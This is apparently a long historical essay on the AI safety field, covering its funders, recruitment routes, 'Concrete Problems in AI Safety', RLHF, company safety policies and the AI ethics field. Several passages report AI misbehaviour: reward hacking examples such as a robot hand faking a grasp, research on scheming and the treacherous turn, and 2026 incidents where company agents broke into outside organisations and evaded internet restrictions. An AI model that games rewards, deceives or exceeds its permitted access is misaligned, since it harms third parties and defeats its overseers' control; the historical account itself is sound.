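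None of these reasons depended on Russell's theory being right. The list of possible research topics began with inverse reinforcement learning, but the published case for the grant would have applied almost as well to a different programme under an equally respected professor. Judged by those reasons, the grant did well, since the centre has had more influence through its graduates than through its theory.

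### A seat on OpenAI's board

Open Philanthropy's next large AI grant was far more controversial. In *OpenAI general support* (2017), the funder announced $30 million over three years for OpenAI, then a nonprofit. According to Good Ventures, Karnofsky would join the board and, with one other director, oversee OpenAI's work on safety and governance. Open Philanthropy expected more benefit from this partnership than from the work its money funded.

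The grant to OpenAI came to $10 million a year, when the forecast for the whole AI safety field in 2017 was $10.5 million. The two figures aren't directly comparable because most of OpenAI's work at the time was on making AI more capable, which was one reason people objected to the grant. Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, counted the grant as larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. He argued that OpenAI, whose backers had pledged $1 billion, stood to gain from a leading safety funder's endorsement rather than from the money. A contributor to a later EA Forum discussion, *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, replied that young organisations often put major backers on their boards, and that Sam Altman was offering an invitation, not selling a seat.

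Open Philanthropy also disclosed personal ties. Karnofsky was engaged to Daniela Amodei and shared a house with her brother Dario, who worked at OpenAI and advised Open Philanthropy. The siblings later left OpenAI and co-founded Anthropic, which Karnofsky joined in 2025. According to Open Philanthropy's *Relationship Disclosure Policy*, it generally stopped publishing such disclosures in August 2017, five months after the grant, and removed most of the old ones from its website, saying that some had intruded on the privacy of staff and grantees. The concern is understandable, but the change left outsiders less able to judge grants in a field where funders and researchers often knew one another well.

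Karnofsky, who left the board in 2021, has said that the seat let Open Philanthropy help with OpenAI's governance at a crucial early time. It is hard to show what a board would have done without one of its members, a point made in the same forum discussion, and outsiders cannot credit any well-known decision to him. The claim that the grant sped up OpenAI is also weak, since Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019. Hoffman's point about endorsement is harder to dismiss, because the grant signalled to people who cared about safety that OpenAI was a sensible place to work.

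### The FTX Future Fund

In 2022 Open Philanthropy briefly had a rival, the FTX Future Fund. It was launched in February by the foundation of Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Bankman-Fried had become an effective altruist as a student, and the philosopher William MacAskill had encouraged him to "earn to give", which means taking a well-paid job and donating much of the salary. The fund planned to give away at least $100 million that year, and possibly as much as $1 billion, to reduce dangers from AI and pandemics and to improve the long-term future in other ways. By September it had committed about $160 million.

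The fund's grants reached people with no connection to effective altruism. In an interview for Hendrix's *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (2024), the researcher Shazeda Ahmed described computer science professors who used the grants to buy themselves out of a term's teaching. She said they saw the money as just a grant from somewhere and did not look into the ideas behind it.

FTX went bankrupt on 11 November 2022. The fund's staff had resigned the day before and warned that it would probably be unable to honour many of its grants. A jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud, and a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison. Some organisations had to give back money they had received. Effective Ventures, the charity that then housed 80,000 Hours, agreed to return about $26.8 million.

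AI safety lost one of its two largest donors within a week, but the field kept growing. Open Philanthropy invited grantees who had lost their funding to apply to it instead, and ChatGPT, released later that month, drew far more attention to the subject. The lost donor had arrived only that year, though, and it is still unknown whether the field could survive the loss of Moskovitz and Tuna.

### How a student becomes a safety researcher

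By the early 2020s a student could go from first hearing about AI safety to a paid job in it through a series of organisations, many of which relied on the same few donors. Some researchers skip several of these organisations, but a typical recruit might go through all of them.

One route into the field is through student groups that read about AI and the future. In *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, an episode of the podcast Overthink, Ahmed says most recruits come from computer science, engineering, statistics, mathematics, physics and philosophy. The usual reading includes *Superintelligence*, Toby Ord's *The Precipice* and MacAskill's books. Some student groups are more than informal clubs. A 2025 count of the field's staff put Harvard's at the equivalent of five full-time workers.

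Through the group's discussions she finds LessWrong, where anyone can write, and where researchers post results and strangers comment on them within hours. The AI Alignment Forum, its more selective offshoot, admits only people who have earned the trust of existing members. According to Transformer, the forum's moderators suggest posting good work on LessWrong first, and do not consider a job in alignment enough for admission.

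She then asks 80,000 Hours what to do with her career. MacAskill and Benjamin Todd founded the charity in Oxford in 2011 and named it after the number of hours in a working life (40 hours a week, 50 weeks a year, for 40 years). It gives free advice and sorts job openings by the problem they address. It long recommended AI safety as important, tractable and neglected. Ahmed objects that the field is no longer neglected, now that so much money has arrived. The charity's job board has sent people to OpenAI and Anthropic as well as to Microsoft and the British government.

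She learns the basics through an online course from BlueDot Impact, a London nonprofit that began in 2022. Participants read papers and discuss them in small groups with a facilitator. BlueDot reports that several thousand people have taken its courses.

For someone who wants to do research, the next step is a fellowship with MATS, the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars programme, which pairs newcomers with experienced researchers for a few months. Applications rose about twentyfold in three years, according to Transformer, and by late 2025 MATS was almost as hard to get into as Harvard. This makes the programme's results hard to interpret, because fellows chosen so carefully would probably find good jobs even if it taught them little.

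Finally, she has to choose an employer. A doctoral student in computer science earns roughly a fifth of the median pay of OpenAI's technical staff. Ahmed mentions $400,000 as a possible salary for alignment work at Anthropic. Nonprofits offer more freedom than companies and move faster than universities, but they have to raise money, and federal agencies have shown little interest in funding alignment.

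Transformer describes the donors behind MATS and ARENA, another training programme, as a tight circle linked to effective altruism. People also move between the funders and the organisations that depend on donations. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, has hired former staff of Open Philanthropy, 80,000 Hours and Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors. The same few funders may therefore support a recruit's course, her fellowship and her first employer.

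### The study by Ahmed and colleagues

The fullest outside account of these routes is the 2024 study published in *First Monday* by Ahmed and four colleagues at Princeton (Klaudia Jaźwińska, Archana Ahlawat, Amy Winecoff and Mona Wang). They examined how the AI safety community forms and sustains itself through its social, intellectual and organisational habits.

Ahmed had known people in this community for years as a graduate student at Berkeley, and saw them as close-knit but outside the mainstream. When Bankman-Fried's money arrived in 2022, she wanted to see what it would do. The researchers began by looking at who received grants from the Future Fund. From there they studied the community's websites, publications and competitions, in what *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) calls an ethnography. They were interested in its "epistemic culture", the habits by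 which a group decides what counts as knowledge. They concentrated on four kinds of activity:

- **Web forums and career advice.** These bring newcomers in, give them a shared vocabulary and direct them to jobs.
- **Forecasting.** Members estimate when advanced AI will arrive and how likely it is to cause a catastrophe. Ahmed says that the community also has its own polling organisations, whose figures reach journalists and policymakers.
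- **Research papers.** Many appear on forums without peer review, and others build on them within days because the problem seems so urgent.
- **Prize competitions.** In September 2022, for instance, the Future Fund offered up to $1.5 million for arguments that would greatly change its staff's view of AI risk.

The study's main finding is that these activities reinforce one another. A forecast that dangerous AI is close makes a career in safety seem urgent. Career advisers send people into research, and the research gives forecasters and policymakers something to cite. Ahmed and her colleagues conclude that effective altruists, longtermists and people worried about extinction have merged into one epistemic community. Its members now work in companies, universities and policy organisations, so its ideas remain influential despite public criticism.

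Ahmed found most of the members she interviewed to be earnest. Some wore effective altruist T-shirts while telling her that they did not accept all the ideas but liked the people. She was more troubled by the lack of disclosure. She and her colleagues found forum posts in which people advised one another to play down a project's links to effective altruism. She noted that there are rules on disclosing tobacco industry funding for research.

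The study is convincing about how the community recruits people and spreads its ideas, but less convincing in its claim that this is one community. A researcher who starts with the grantees of an effective altruist fund will find many people with ties to effective altruism and miss an engineer who works on reliability for other reasons. The study deliberately left out comparable groups, such as AI ethics researchers, so it can't show that AI safety is more closed than those groups. It also doesn't assess the quality of the community's research. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* criticises the study for proposing no standards of quality, and offers a code that would require researchers to share their materials and disclose attempts to break their own systems.

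The critics' peer review is open to question too, because their study came out in a special issue on AI and power whose contributors reviewed one another's papers. The editors explained that earlier reviewers elsewhere had discouraged such authors from writing about power at all. Safety researchers give a similar reason for building their own forums, saying that the established ones would not take their subject seriously.

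### Is the field too insular?

Transformer presents the argument that this closeness harms the research. One example is mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by examining its internal workings. Specialists in language processing complain that newcomers from AI safety ignore the mainstream literature and rediscover existing methods. Dan Hendrycks, director of the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, calls the enthusiasm for mechanistic interpretability misguided and blames Anthropic's leaders and sympathetic grantmakers for it.

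Another example concerns "scheming", in which a model secretly pursues goals its developers did not intend. Researchers compared studies of scheming with attempts to teach apes language about 50 years ago, when scientists who hoped for a result read too much into the animals' signs. The researchers pointed out that a small, overlapping set of authors had written most of the scheming papers and already expected very powerful AI soon.

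Insiders who criticize the field risk losing relationships and funding. Carla Cremer and Luke Kemp published a critique of existential-risk research in 2021, and Cremer wrote that they had lost friends, collaborators and mentors over it. Some people warned that donors might stop funding them. Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, add that some of the feared harms lie in the future, so researchers get little feedback on whether their strategies work. In most sciences a failed prediction would eventually correct a shared mistake, but in this field that correction may come too late or never.

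Safety researchers reply that they had little choice. Until recently most academics regarded the subject as "very fringe", in the words of David Krueger, a professor in Montreal. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the nonprofit Apollo Research, says that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which he compares to three years in other fields. Peer review in computer science also has problems, including reviewers who delegate the work to ChatGPT. Other machine-learning researchers also post papers online before review. *A World in which AI Evaluates AI*, a 2026 sociology paper that maps co-authorship, finds that researchers with mixed credentials connect universities with companies, which suggests the community is less isolated than its critics imply.

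The defence works for slow journals, but it doesn't explain why people who can publish instantly so often overlook relevant work by outsiders. When Krueger asked safety researchers why they avoided the usual venues, a common answer was that they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to. Talking only to colleagues saves time but makes errors harder to catch.

The concentration of money is the more serious problem. Researchers can post a paper online if a journal rejects it, but if the main donor turns them down, they may find no other funding. Transformer published these criticisms even though it gets most of its funding from Open Philanthropy, so depending on that money does not stop everyone from speaking out.

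### A new name

On 18 November 2025 Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving. The new name, from the mathematical term for a multiplier, reflects its aim to multiply other people's giving as well as Moskovitz and Tuna's. It turned its programmes into funds that other donors can join. By then it had directed more than $4 billion across all its causes.

The change has so far done little to spread the cost of AI safety work among more donors. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reports that outside donors had given more than $300 million on the organisation's advice, mostly for global health. Coefficient itself gave more than $205 million to work on transformative AI between January 2024 and late 2025, or roughly $100 million a year.

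Coefficient's claim that it "jumpstarted" the field from 2015 overstates its role in the first two years. According to *Changes in funding in the AI safety field*, spending doubled in 2015 mainly because MIRI grew and companies began to take part. It doubled again in 2016, to about $6.6 million, helped by the FLI grants, most of which Musk funded. Company spending in these figures is roughly estimated at $300,000 per researcher, so part of the growth came from people moving from nonprofits to better-paid company jobs. Open Philanthropy's influence is much clearer later, when it paid for training programmes and whole organisations.

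### How many people, and whose money?

A count from September 2025 found about 1,100 full-time staff in the field, up from about 400 in 2022. Around 600 did technical research and 500 did policy, advocacy and other non-technical work. Technical staff had doubled in three years, while non-technical staff had grown fivefold. Some of that increase may reflect a more thorough search.

The person who made the count used web searches and an AI research tool to find organisations, then visited their websites and estimated how many people at each one worked on AI safety. The list has 70 technical organisations and 45 others. Some entries are probably too high. The list gives 25 staff for the Leverhulme Centre in Cambridge, but a researcher there thought perhaps a quarter of its work was relevant. Other entries look low, such as 15 technical staff for OpenAI. The count also leaves out academics who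 work on safety without using the label, and many researchers in China. One critic suggested calling the total the number of people at AI safety organisations, which is more accurate.

Governments may have overtaken philanthropists as funders around 2023, but the evidence is thin. In April of that year Britain announced £100 million for a taskforce on advanced AI. This was more than Coefficient later gave to the subject in a typical year, but it was a commitment rather than a year's spending. Staff numbers are evidence against a government lead, since the British and American institutes and the European Union's AI Office together had about 135 people in the 2025 count, or 12 per cent of the total. A full comparison for 2026 would also need AI companies' safety budgets, which the companies do not publish.

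The OpenAI Foundation may become a much larger donor. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the foundation, its nonprofit parent, kept a 26 per cent stake in the business. Much of the foundation's wealth consists of those shares rather than cash, according to the Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge*. One early round of grants gave $40.5 million to groups working on civic engagement and jobs. If the foundation began to fund AI safety on a large scale, it could end the field's dependence on Moskovitz and Tuna, but many researchers would then rely on money whose value depends on OpenAI's.

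## "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" and the safety teams inside companies

Many AI safety researchers now work for the companies that build AI. Three of those companies began partly out of fear of what AI might do: DeepMind in London in 2010, OpenAI in San Francisco in 2015, and Anthropic in San Francisco in 2021.

### Why worried people started AI companies

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that can do practically any cognitive task a person can. In a 2011 interview on LessWrong, Legg gave a 50 per cent chance that such a machine would exist by 2028. According to TIME, he would raise the dangers of AGI with job applicants to see how they reacted, because many people found the subject "completely bonkers". He went on to lead DeepMind's technical team on AGI safety. In 2023 he gave a 70 per cent chance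 that he and others would solve the alignment problem by 2028.

*Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023) reports that DeepMind's founders got their first large investment after Eliezer Yudkowsky introduced Hassabis to Peter Thiel. Thiel and his venture capital firm put £1.4 million into the company. Hassabis later met Elon Musk, who wanted to colonise Mars as a refuge from dangers on Earth. Hassabis pointed out that superintelligent machines could follow people there, which Musk had not considered. Musk soon invested in DeepMind too.

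When Google and Facebook tried to buy DeepMind, its founders set two conditions. Nobody could use its technology for military purposes, and an independent board of technologists and ethicists had to oversee any AGI. Facebook offered the founders more money but refused the conditions, so they sold to Google for $650 million. The board first met in August 2015. The conditions did not make DeepMind independent, and in 2021 the Wall Street Journal reported that Google had rejected its request for more autonomy.

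Musk did not trust Google with AGI. He had quarrelled that summer with its chief executive, Larry Page, who was happy for people to merge or compete with intelligent machines. Sam Altman, who then ran a start-up incubator, wrote in a 2015 message quoted in Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, so "someone other than Google" should do it first. In November he proposed bylaws requiring the board's consent before the new organisation released any technology that might endanger humanity, according to emails that OpenAI later published. OpenAI opened the next month as a nonprofit.

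Altman's reasoning holds only if the new organisation is more careful than its rivals and its arrival does not make them hurry. DeepMind's founders had also thought that understanding the risks made them the right people to build AGI. Their caution did not reassure Musk, who feared that Hassabis might create an "AGI dictatorship".

### The five problems and the cleaning robot

In June 2016, six researchers published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), a list of five safety problems that people could start working on immediately. Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Dan Mané worked at Google Brain, Google's deep learning group, and John Schulman at OpenAI. Jacob Steinhardt was at Stanford and Paul Christiano at Berkeley. The paper covers accidents, which it defines as unintended and harmful behaviour that results from poor design. It illustrates each problem with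 an imaginary robot that cleans an office.

**Negative side effects.** The robot knocks over a vase because that is the quickest way across the room. Its designers could subtract points for broken vases, but they cannot list everything it should leave alone. They might instead penalise any change to the room, using the distance *d*(*s*ₜ, *s*₀) between its state at time *t* and its original state. But the robot would then have a reason to stop people from moving their own chairs. The designers could avoid this by comparing *s*ₜ with the state the room would have been in if the robot had done nothing. However, doing nothing is dangerous when the robot is carrying a heavy box. The penalty also depends on how the designers measure distance, since a spinning fan may count as unchanging or constantly changing.

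"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" illustrates reward hacking with a cleaning robot. If the robot earns points for seeing no mess, it can close its eyes. Or the designers may notice that a robot that cleans well uses a lot of bleach and reward it for using bleach, and it then pours bleach down the drain. Economists know this as Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. One of the paper's suggestions is to leave a loophole on purpose and stop the robot if it uses it. But a sufficiently capable robot might recognise the trap and avoid it while cheating elsewhere.

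The third problem, scalable oversight, arises because people lack the time to carefully evaluate everything a system does. The robot should throw away sweet wrappers but keep a stray phone. It could ask the staff about every object, but they would soon tire of answering. It therefore has to learn which easily observed signals, such as visible dirt, predict what people would say after a careful inspection.

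**Safe exploration** is the problem of learning by trial and error when some errors are too harmful to make even once. The robot may try different ways of mopping, but it must not put a wet mop in an electrical socket.

**Distributional shift** means that a system meets conditions unlike those it trained in. A robot that learned to clean on a factory floor might use harsh chemicals in an office, or wash somebody's pet with soap. One statistical remedy is to give more weight to training examples that resemble the new conditions. If accented speech makes up 5 per cent of a speech program's training data but 50 per cent of what its users say, each accented example gets a weight of 50/5 = 10, and every other example gets 50/95, or about 0.53. This works only if the same sounds correspond to the same words in training and in use, an assumption that Amodei and colleagues call untestable. Reweighting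 also cannot help with an accent missing from the training data.

### Why researchers took up the list

A machine-learning researcher could work on any of these problems without believing in superintelligence. Amodei and colleagues wrote that extreme scenarios could lead to "unnecessarily speculative discussions that lack precision". They proposed experiments that a doctoral student could run, such as training a program to move a block past a different set of vases each time. They described the research at MIRI and FHI as more philosophical than their own and less concerned with modern machine learning.

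"Concrete Problems" shared many of the philosophers' underlying worries. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, credit it with turning them into a technical research agenda. They connect side effects with Bostrom's paperclip maximiser, and scalable oversight with the question of how people could supervise a superintelligence. The five problems do not include the treacherous turn, in which a system behaves well only until it is strong enough to stop pretending. That would have been hard to study with the AI systems of 2016.

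Company teams soon built tests for such problems. In 2017 a DeepMind group that included Legg, Jan Leike and the FLI co-founder Viktoriya Krakovna released AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small computer games in which a program can earn a high score by doing things its designers don't want. OpenAI released Safety Gym in 2019 for studying safe exploration.

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, Raji and Dobbe (2024) compared three of the five problems with real failures and found that the causes were often human. A self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 while its safety operator was looking at a phone. Uber's managers had a way to check on operators but rarely used it, and federal investigators faulted the company's "inadequate safety culture". In a fatal Tesla crash in 2016, the driver could have taken over at any time, but he had come to rely too much on the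 automation. A cancer centre in Texas spent $62 million on an IBM system. Privacy law prevented the system from using patients' records, so it learned from published guidelines instead, and no doctor trusted it enough to use it on a patient.

The car crashes show that a working override is not enough if the person in charge of it has stopped paying attention, a problem the cleaning robot example does not illustrate. But Raji and Dobbe chose cases that fit their argument, so the cases do not show how often technical faults cause accidents. Uber's software also failed to identify the pedestrian, and better research on distributional shift might have helped.

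### Learning from human preferences

The year after the paper came out, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind worked together on scalable oversight. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, wanted to teach a program tasks that people can recognise but cannot easily demonstrate or put into a formula. A backflip by a one-legged simulated robot is one example. Their method has four steps, which run over and over at the same time:

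1. The program controls the robot, at first clumsily, and the system records what happens.
2. A person watches two clips, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one. The person can also call a tie or decline to compare them.
3. A second neural network, the reward predictor, learns to score the robot's behaviour so that the preferred clips get higher totals.
4. The program practises earning high scores from the predictor, which produces new clips to compare.

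The predictor turns its scores into a forecast of the person's choice. If it gives the first clip a total of *R*₁ and the second a total of *R*₂, the probability that the person prefers the first is

exp(*R*₁) / (exp(*R*₁) + exp(*R*₂)).

With totals of 3 and 1, the predicted chance that the person picks the first clip is 88 per cent. If the person picks the second, training changes the scores to raise the predicted chance of that choice. Chess ratings work similarly, since the gap between two players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other. The researchers also assumed people answer at random 10 per cent of the time, because they sometimes press the wrong button even when the choice is obvious.

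The robot learned to do repeated backflips, landing upright each time, from 900 comparisons made in less than an hour. The researchers made those comparisons themselves, but for most of the standard tests they used contractors, who took three to five seconds per pair of clips. On eight simulated robotics tasks, about 700 comparisons gave results close to those of ordinary reinforcement learning with the true score. Atari games were harder. With 5,500 comparisons, the program did better than ordinary training on a driving game, because people rewarded any progress towards overtaking, but it never got past the first level of Q\*bert. The comparisons for one game cost about $36 at the American minimum wage, and the computing cost about $25.

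People had to keep giving feedback throughout training. When the researchers collected comparisons only at the beginning, a program playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, which led to very long rallies. OpenAI's announcement of the research described another failure. A simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object instead moved between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it.

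Christiano and colleagues noted that their method could count as a special case of the Berkeley centre's assistance game in which the human can act only by stating preferences. But unlike the robot in the off-switch game, the 2017 program did not defer to people when its estimate of the reward was uncertain. It used that uncertainty only to choose which clips to show them, and otherwise acted on its best estimate.

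### From backflips to chatbots

OpenAI then applied the method to language, with written answers in place of video clips. For InstructGPT, a model it released in January 2022, contractors first wrote examples of good answers for the model to imitate. They then ranked several of the model's answers to the same request, and OpenAI trained a reward predictor on these rankings. Finally, OpenAI trained the model to write answers that the predictor scored highly. Evaluators preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. OpenAI trained ChatGPT in much the same way and released it that November. The method, now known as reinforcement learning from human feedback, became a standard part of training chatbots at other companies too.

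Critics inside the safety field argue that this research sped up the race to build powerful AI. Earlier language models often ignored a question or continued it with more questions. Training on human judgements made them easy to use and therefore to sell. ChatGPT alarmed Google, which hurried to release its own chatbot, Bard. The critics also say the method may hide misalignment, because it rewards answers that look good to a tired contractor, just as the robot hand looked good on camera.

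Christiano defended the research in an essay in early 2023. He argued that researchers had to get a simple method working before they could try harder ones, and that the method had only a modest effect on the pace of AI. He added that without it, people would have taken longer to recognize what models could do, and progress might have been more abrupt once they did.

The InstructGPT result favours the critics, because people preferred the output of a small model trained with the method to that of a model a hundred times its size, which gave the method obvious commercial value. But part of that gain came from imitating the contractors' examples, which needs no reward predictor. Companies also had strong commercial reasons to make their models follow instructions, and would probably have found a way to do so within a few years. The method did give safety researchers a practical way to influence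 how a model behaves. It also made their work hard to separate from product development, because a chatbot that follows instructions is both better aligned with its user and more useful to its maker.

### Anthropic and the fight over OpenAI

Musk left OpenAI in 2018 after failing to take control of it. OpenAI needed money, so the next year Altman set up a for-profit company under the nonprofit and raised $1 billion from Microsoft. Dario Amodei, who led OpenAI's work on large language models, thought the deal was making OpenAI too commercial. According to Metz and colleagues, he and other researchers tried to persuade the board to remove Altman, and left when that failed. In 2021 a group of about 15 founded Anthropic, including Amodei, who became chief executive, and Olah, his co-author on "Concrete Problems".

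Anthropic's founders thought that if powerful AI was coming anyway, companies focused on safety should be among those building the most advanced models. Altman had made a similar argument about Google in 2015. This strategy is expensive, and in 2023 Anthropic agreed to investments from Amazon and Google worth up to $6 billion.

OpenAI's nonprofit board still had the power to dismiss the company's chief executive, and on 17 November 2023 it dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with its members. Metz and colleagues report that the directors no longer trusted him to build AI that would benefit humanity. Almost all the staff threatened to leave, and investors pressed for his return. After five days he was back, and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving the board. A law firm that later reviewed the dismissal for OpenAI found that it was caused by a breakdown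 of trust, not by concerns about product safety.

During the crisis, the board had the legal authority to put the mission first, but the company could not operate without its staff. This confirmed Belfield's point that AI companies have to listen to workers who are hard to replace. Google's staff had used that power to oppose a military contract, while OpenAI's staff used it to bring back their chief executive. Many OpenAI employees held shares whose value depended on the company's survival.

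A few months before the crisis, OpenAI had set up a "superalignment" team under Leike and Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, to work out within four years how to control AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then. In one experiment, the researchers trained GPT-4 on answers from the much weaker GPT-2, as a stand-in for people supervising a superintelligence. GPT-4 outperformed GPT-2. In May 2024 Sutskever and Leike resigned, and OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its remaining members to other groups. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and soon joined Anthropic. Fortune reported, citing unnamed sources, that the team never received the promised computing power.

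### How "safety" changed its meaning at OpenAI

OpenAI talked about safety more than ever in those years. Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026), in *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, counted words in 424 articles on the company's website from December 2015 to July 2025. Some of the yearly totals were:

| Word | 2016 | 2019 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, safety | 13 | 121 | 64 | 384 | 687 |
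| Risk | 2 | 19 | 45 | 203 | 386 |
| Alignment | 0 | 5 | 57 | 37 | 40 |
| Ethics | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 7 |

These are raw counts, so some of the increase may only mean that OpenAI published more. The phrases around the word "safety" show more clearly how its use changed, from a set of research problems to mostly procedures for running a company and releasing a product. From 2016 to 2018, when OpenAI rarely mentioned safety, typical phrases included "concrete safety problem", which echoed the 2016 paper. In 2019 many of the mentions were about Safety Gym. Between 2020 and 2022 the company began to write about safety incidents and bounties, and in 2023 and 2024 about safety risks and its safety and security committee. By 2025, "safety check" and "safety testing" were common.

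The meaning of "policy" changed in a similar way. In 2017 it usually meant the rule a program uses to choose its actions, and by 2023 it often meant rules for people.

Wilfley and colleagues conclude that OpenAI is engaged in "ethics washing", using reassuring words instead of accepting constraints. Their counts cannot show this, because the study does not examine what OpenAI did, and a company with millions of users has good reasons to write about testing and incidents. Still, the word "ethics" is strikingly rare. Only 16 of the articles used it in any form, and one of the articles that used it most did so because a new executive had once been chief ethics and compliance officer at Uber.

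OpenAI has also changed one sentence in its founding announcement. The sentence originally said that AI should be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely", according to the copy Conn posted for FLI in *OpenAI Announced* (2015) and to MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015). On the company's website, it now ends "as possible" (OpenAI, 2015).

### Promises to pause, and actual pauses

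In September 2023 Anthropic published a Responsible Scaling Policy, which tied its safeguards to what its models could do. If tests showed that a model could, for example, give serious help to someone making a biological weapon, Anthropic had to have specified protections in place before releasing it. If it could not provide adequate protections, it would pause. OpenAI and Google DeepMind soon published frameworks with similar thresholds. Each company wrote its own framework and could change it.

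In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development without adequate safeguards, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). It would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy relies more on published safety plans and risk reports. The case for the change is that if one careful company stops, less careful ones take the lead. But the condition for a pause is least likely to be met when competition is fiercest, because no company then has a significant lead.

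Both companies did pause some work later that year, after security incidents involving their own models. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July, and Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests. In August OpenAI announced that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks. In September, after another agent got around restrictions on its internet access, OpenAI paused further training and other work on its most capable models. It also shelved a planned release because the model did not reliably stay within its set limits, according to Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The pauses delayed the companies' work and probably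 cost them money, but each company decided for itself what to stop and when to resume.

Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, the industry to coordinate the pace of progress, and governments to cooperate globally. A letter from employees, "Pacing the Frontier", also addressed the pace of progress. Anthropic immediately committed to the outside evaluators, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. A voluntary White House accord that month added a promise of external auditors. Coordinating the pace of progress is harder because it requires competitors to agree. Days after the essay, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that the industry did not need to slow down together.

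## AI ethics, AI safety and the open letters of 2023

While AI companies were hiring safety researchers, other researchers were studying the harm AI systems were already doing to people. They built a separate field, AI ethics, with its own conferences, institutes and donors. In the spring of 2023, two open letters led newspapers and government ministers to discuss the fear that AI could cause human extinction, and the two fields argued in public about which dangers deserved attention.

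### How AI ethics became a field

Computer scientists who worried about biased algorithms had met at workshops since 2014. In February 2018 they held a full conference, now known as FAccT (Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency), in New York. The AI, Ethics, and Society conference (AIES) began the same month. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh count 1,775 papers from the two conferences up to July 2025 and note that AI safety still has no equivalent.

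Kate Crawford of Microsoft and Meredith Whittaker of Google founded the AI Now Institute at New York University in 2017, after running a symposium with the Obama White House the year before. The institute's researchers studied how AI affected workers, civil rights and public services. In 2018 they proposed that government agencies publish an assessment of the likely effects of any automated system before buying the system.

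The best-known paper from the first FAccT conference is "Gender Shades", by Joy Buolamwini of MIT and Timnit Gebru, then at Microsoft. They tested three commercial programs that guess from a photograph whether someone is a man or a woman. The usual test collections contained mostly light-skinned faces, so they gathered 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries. In August 2018 Buolamwini and Inioluwa Deborah Raji tested newer versions of the same programs. The error rates were:

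| Program | Lighter-skinned men | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned women, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 0.0% | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 0.8% | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 0.3% | 34.7% | 17.0% |

Microsoft's original program classified 93.7 per cent of the faces correctly, so anyone who looked only at the overall figure would have missed that it misclassified one darker-skinned woman in five. The companies fixed much of the problem within months. Buolamwini and Gebru could test products that people were already using, while safety researchers who feared superintelligence had no such product to test.

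### "Stochastic Parrots" and Gebru's departure from Google

Gebru moved to Google, where she and Margaret Mitchell led a team on ethical AI. In 2020 they and several others, including the linguist Emily Bender, wrote "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a critique of the large language models that Google and its rivals were building. They pointed out that training such models uses a lot of energy, and that the people most exposed to climate change seldom benefit from the models. They also argued that text from the web overrepresents some groups. Reddit, for example, had helped determine which web pages went into one model's training data, and two-thirds of its American users were men. The "parrot" in the title is a program that strings words together according to how likely they are, without reference to what they mean. Readers supply the meaning, and may trust the program too much as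 a result.

Google's managers told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google's employees. She set conditions for doing so and said she would otherwise arrange a date to leave. In December 2020 Google told her it was accepting her resignation, but Gebru says Google fired her. Jeff Dean, Google's head of AI research, said the paper had ignored relevant work on making models more efficient and less biased. More than 2,000 Google employees signed a protest. Google dismissed Mitchell two months later, saying she had broken its security rules.

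FAccT published the paper in March 2021. That December Gebru founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), with money from the Ford and MacArthur foundations, so she could do research without depending on a technology company.

### What the fields had in common

At first, the two fields shared several employers and meeting places. Google employed three of the six people who wrote "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" and later hired Gebru and Mitchell. The Future of Humanity Institute and Data & Society, a New York institute that studies technology's social effects, both soon joined the Partnership on AI, which large technology companies founded in 2016. FLI's 2015 research priorities covered jobs and privacy as well as superintelligence.

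AIES accepted papers from both sides. At its 2022 meeting, Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen's *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* argued that existing AI could worsen known existential risks without reaching human-level intelligence. A recommendation system that spread false rumours during a pandemic would be an example.

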